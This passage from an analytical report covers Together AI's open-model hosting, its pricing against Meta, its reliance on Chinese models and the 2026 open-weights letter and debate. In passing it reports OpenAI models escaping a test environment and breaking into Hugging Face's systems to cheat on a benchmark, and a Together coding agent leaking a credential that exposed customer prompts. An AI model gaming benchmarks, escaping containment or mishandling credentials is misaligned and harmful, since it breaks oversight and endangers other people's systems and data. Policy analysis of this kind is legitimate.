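By the day after the launch, Together and four other hosts were all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark Open, according to *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison by ModelIndex.ai. Meta charges the same for its closed Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. The hosts may have matched Meta's price, or their agreements may have influenced what they charge. If Meta takes a share of their revenue, they earn less than Meta does on the same sale, leaving aside any difference in running costs.

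Meta has two further advantages, a newer model and a cheaper tier. It was already selling Muse Spark 1.3 when it released the weights of a model based on 1.2. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* reports Meta's internal finding that version 1.3 uses about 25% fewer tokens than 1.2, which makes the same job cheaper at the same price per token. Meta's "contributor" tier costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. A coding job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost about $1.68 on Together, before any discount for repeated input, and $0.12 on the contributor tier. That tier allows only 100 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier, so it would not suit a large business.

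Together can compete in other ways. It can run an open-weight model on hardware reserved for one customer, who can later take the same model to another host. It can also offer models from Meta's rivals.

### The Chinese models in Together's catalogue

Many of the models Together promoted in the autumn of 2026 were Chinese. Together AI's *Together Link* introduces a product that connects open models to the coding agents customers already use. It names two models, GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. Together promises that the product will cut spending on models by more than half. Other posts announced Tencent's Hy4 and a speech model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The sample code in Together's documentation calls Kimi K3. Of six announcements in the banner on Together's website that season, one compared two versions of GLM 5.3 and none concerned a Meta model.

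Partial counts of the catalogue give a similar picture. A software package on pkg.go.dev, a directory for the programming language Go, includes what its developers call a representative slice of Together's models. Of the twelve models in this slice, eight are Chinese, two are from OpenAI, one is from the American start-up Essential AI and one is Meta's Llama 3.3. The slice probably predates both of Meta's new open-weight models, because it includes Kimi K2.6, an older version than the one Together now promotes. Of the six models that Together's website features for fine-tuning, three are Chinese and one is Llama 4 Maverick. Together's model library, which also covers images, video and speech, has models from at least nine Chinese organisations, including DeepSeek, ByteDance and MiniMax.

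By these counts, Chinese models make up between half and two thirds of the language models that Together features, and Meta's make up between a twelfth and a sixth. The counts don't measure how much customers use each model. One popular Llama model could get more traffic than several Chinese ones, and Together may have kept the remaining Llama models because established customers still rely on them.

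Low prices explain only part of the Chinese models' prominence, as a selection of Together's charges per million tokens shows. They come from Together AI's own pages, ModelIndex.ai and LLM Gateway:

| Model | Maker | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba (China) | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | $1.00 | $4.05 |
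| Muse Glimmer | Meta (US) | $0.35 | $1.50 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax (China) | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | $0.30 | $1.20 |

The most expensive model here and the two cheapest are all Chinese. Quality also matters, since the Chinese models led Meta's own comparison in coding, which is what Together Link is for.

Together encourages customers not to commit to any one model family. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* recommends keeping the model separate from the rest of a company's software, so that a new open model can replace the old one "in minutes". This protects Together when a supplier changes course, as Meta did in April 2026. But more of its suppliers are now Chinese, which exposes it to decisions in Beijing and to the American debate over restricting Chinese models.

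## Public statements on open models, and the dispute over their safety

Together has joined two public statements on open models. Vipul Ved Prakash signed the first in July 2023 to support Meta's release of Llama 2. The company signed the second in the summer of 2026, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, which by then made up much of Together's catalogue.

### Meta's statement of July 2023

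In the three-sentence statement of 2023, the signatories supported "an open innovation approach to AI". They held that responsible openness gives everyone a stake in how AI develops and brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust". They also expected that opening "today's Llama models" would let everyone benefit. The word "today's", which is also in the title Meta gave the statement, limits the endorsement to the models of 2023, so the signatories did not promise to back the release of far more capable ones.

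About 100 people signed, each under their own name and job title. Seven came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and three from Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. Executives signed from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and from likely users of the models such as Zoom, Shopify and DoorDash. The academics came from Berkeley and Harvard, and from Kinshasa, Pretoria and São Paulo. The United Arab Emirates' minister for AI also signed.

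The statement did not bind its signatories. Alexandr Wang signed as head of Scale AI, and three years later he ran the Meta division that released Muse Spark without its weights. Prakash benefited immediately, since Together released its first adapted Llama 2 model ten days after Meta released Llama 2.

### The open letter of July 2026

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that Moonshot AI unveiled in mid-July 2026, prompted the second statement. Moonshot said the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the release unsettled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

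Officials had already discussed at least one measure aimed at companies like Together. PPC Land, a marketing news site, summarised Axios reporting that the White House had considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared it would harm innovation stopped the order, which could have restricted Together's hosting of Chinese models. Together has since added more of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, according to Together AI's *Changelog* (2026).

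Nvidia and Microsoft led the industry's response, an open letter dated 24 July. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. Together and its rivals Fireworks, Baseten and Modal are not among them, but all four are on the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had passed 270 names by 3 August. OpenAI and Google joined over the first weekend. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

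Twelve of the AI Alliance's 57 founding members signed the letter:

| Kind of founding member | Number | Signed the 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 10 | 7 (AMD, Dell, IBM, Intel, Meta, Red Hat, ServiceNow) |
| Start-ups and smaller companies | 15 | 4 (Hugging Face, LangChain, Sakana AI, Together AI) |
| Universities and academic bodies | 20 | 0 |
| Public science bodies | 5 | 0 |
| Non-profits | 7 | 1 (Linux Foundation) |

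The universities' absence probably means little, because the letter was mainly from businesses to American policymakers. Of the Alliance's 25 founding companies, 11 signed. Anyscale, Cerebras and Stability AI were among those that did not.

Such a broad list of signatories is little help in judging any one company on it. OpenAI, Google and Amazon all signed, though OpenAI and Google offer mostly closed models. Signatories had to oppose premature restrictions on open models but did not have to release one. Together signed after the first wave, as did most of its competitors, so a refusal would have been far more informative than its signature.

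Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched a narrower coalition to develop open tools for cybersecurity. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 inaugural partners, including Fireworks, Anyscale and Hugging Face, but not Together. Meta isn't listed either, so absence is no sign of opposition to open models. Still, Together passed up or missed a chance to do more than sign the letter.

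### The case in the letter

The signatories first argued that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without training their own. They said these organisations could pay for the most capable models only for hard problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for the rest.

The next argument was that open models increase competition. When many organisations can adapt and run the same model, they compete in cloud services, chips and applications as well as in model-making. Customers also gain control, because they can keep their data on their own systems, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier. Together sells this control, and its competition with other hosts of the same Llama models is a fair example of the rivalry the letter describes.

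On security, the signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argued against a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argued that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models, they said, let many more researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

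That last argument relies on an only partly sound comparison with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. When someone finds a flaw in a web server, its operators want to fix it because it endangers them, but a person who wants to misuse a model doesn't want a better safeguard and can keep using the old copy.

The letter's signatories also defended distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They favored "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" over broad restrictions for dealing with unlawful extraction from closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this the letter's one surprising element. The position suits Together, which can earn money when customers distill models.

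The signatories asked the government to avoid restrictions, give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

### Anthropic's position and the problem of recall

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse a model.

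Amodei's chief fear was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's and use them for military dominance or repression, a danger that would be the same whether or not it published the weights. His second concern was that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models might also behave harmfully without anyone directing them to. Open weights matter to this concern because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and the developer cannot withdraw a release.

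Developers cannot withdraw published weights, so testing before release is their last chance to fix a problem for every user. Suppose a model turns out, six months after release, to give useful help with a weapon. A developer that kept the weights can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off, and the change reaches every user. One that published them can release a safer version, but existing copies still work as before.

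Amodei therefore wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He took no position on whether open models are more dangerous in practice, which he thought testing should settle. He mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer.

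Amodei agreed with the signatories on access, customer control and, for at least some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years even in the best case, as the American Covid vaccine programme showed.

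Nvidia cited a recent example in favour of open models. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but they refused because the material looked dangerous. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions.

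This incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can switch off or restrict, and it is also evidence that keeping weights closed doesn't prevent serious attacks. But it was a cyber incident in which the victim could respond quickly, so it is weak evidence against the biological example. OpenAI could also still restrict its models afterwards, which a developer can't do once others have downloaded the weights.

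Another reply is that a restriction takes capability away only from people who follow the rules. Earlier that summer, a US export-control order had led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide, and Anthropic objected that other models already offered the same capability. The Next Web saw the same reasoning in the letter. Amodei had himself used a similar argument against banning Chinese models, so the objection applies more to his testing plan. Tests bind only the developers who submit to them, and one capable developer elsewhere could defeat their purpose by refusing.

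Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and thought that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, did not expect China to accept the same constraints. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that a testing agency, which he called "a DMV for AI", would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage. Neither the letter nor the Hugging Face incident can settle their disagreement about what China would do.

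### What a host can control

At the launch of the AI Alliance, Prakash called openness the path to safe AI. His own business is an awkward example of this, because people who use an open-weight model through Together never handle the weights. Together therefore has much the same means of control as a company with a closed model. It can filter requests, keep logs, refuse customers and stop offering a model.

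Together offered one such control, Llama Guard, with Llama 3.1. Llama Guard is a separate model from Meta that checks text for several categories of unsafe content. According to Together AI (2024), developers could use it on its own as a classifier or as a filter around another model. When it filters both requests and answers, Llama Guard first checks the user's request. If the request passes, the main model writes an answer, which Llama Guard checks before the user sees it. Together presented the filter as a tool for developers and did not say it would screen every customer's traffic.

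None of this affects people who download the weights. They can run the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at full size, on a single good graphics card, with no filter unless they add one. They can also remove the model's safety training. Anthropic's post cites the UK AI Security Institute as saying that people can strip the safeguards from released weights and pass on copies that nobody monitors.

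Together's filters matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A host makes these powerful models available to anyone with a credit card, and a user who is refused at least loses time and money. A well-funded group could still rent servers and run the model itself. If Together stopped hosting a dangerous model, it would end its own involvement, but the weights would remain in circulation.

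Hosting can therefore make open models safer to use, though it does so by restoring some of the control that developers gave up when they released them. The benefits specific to openness come from outside research and from cases such as Hugging Face's, where the user had to run the model without a supplier's permission.

### Prakash's case in 2026

By July 2026 Prakash was making a different argument. In an interview at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he recommended open-weight models for their cost and the control they give a business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026). The article included nothing about protection against misuse, which is what the letter meant by safety. This may be partly because the audience was corporate and Together AI was a sponsor of the summit.

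Prakash said Together's customers saw closed models cost six to 60 times as much as open ones. The ratio depends heavily on which models are compared, because prices vary even among the open models Together offers. It charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $1.20 for MiniMax M3.

He also said Together's traffic had grown in nine months from 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion. The first number looks too low, because at a dollar per million tokens, Together would have earned just $30,000 a month.

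His argument about control was that customers could decide where to store their data and did not have to share it with "a company that trains models", and that a model they had adapted to their own data would become part of their intellectual property.

An incident that Together disclosed on 21 November weakens the claim about data. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers that some prompts they had sent to its shared inference service in June and July had leaked. Together had collected samples for testing and stored them in a private repository. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), one of the company's AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code, and an intruder downloaded the samples. Most of the requests were sent on four days, the last of which was 14 July, the day SiliconANGLE published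 the interview.

The leak doesn't refute the case for open weights, because a business that runs an open model on its own machines keeps its prompts there. It can't do that with a closed model available only from the maker. But a customer of a shared service has to trust the host, whoever made the model. The logs that help a host catch misuse also hold customers' data that someone can steal.

Prakash has made a scientific case for open models as well as a business one. When Together joined the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy science programme, he argued that science moves fastest when researchers can see inside a model, as quoted in ContentEngine's *Together AI Joins U.S. Department of Energy’s Genesis Mission*. This argument is closer than his business case to the "visibility" and "scrutiny" of the 2023 statement.

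### Who gains from open weights

How a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Sellers of chips and other infrastructure gain from every additional model, while frontier labs charge for access to models that only they hold. Together fits this pattern because it both sells inference and rents out chips.

Critics have made the same charge against the closed labs. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all missing from the first list and would gain most from a crackdown. Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". But OpenAI and Google signed within days, and Amodei opposed a ban, though he acknowledged it would shield American labs from competition.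 Mandatory testing could still favour closed models, because an open model might have to pass with its safeguards removed.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya questioned Anthropic's consistency, finding the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on pirated books. It also said the argument about China was about which state should hold powerful AI, which may be sound American policy but is not an argument about safety. These criticisms have some force against two of Amodei's three measures, but they do not address his point about irrevocable release, which the letter's signatories had themselves conceded.

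An interested party may still be right, and some of Together's claims are easy to check. Customers can compare prices, try a model on their own work and switch hosts if the service disappoints. If Prakash has exaggerated the savings, they will see it in their bills. They cannot check the safety claim this way, because if someone uses downloaded weights in an attack, the victims will probably be neither Together nor its customers, and the price of inference will not reflect the harm. Together can prosper whether or not open weights make the world safer, so its success and its signature are weak evidence of whether they do.
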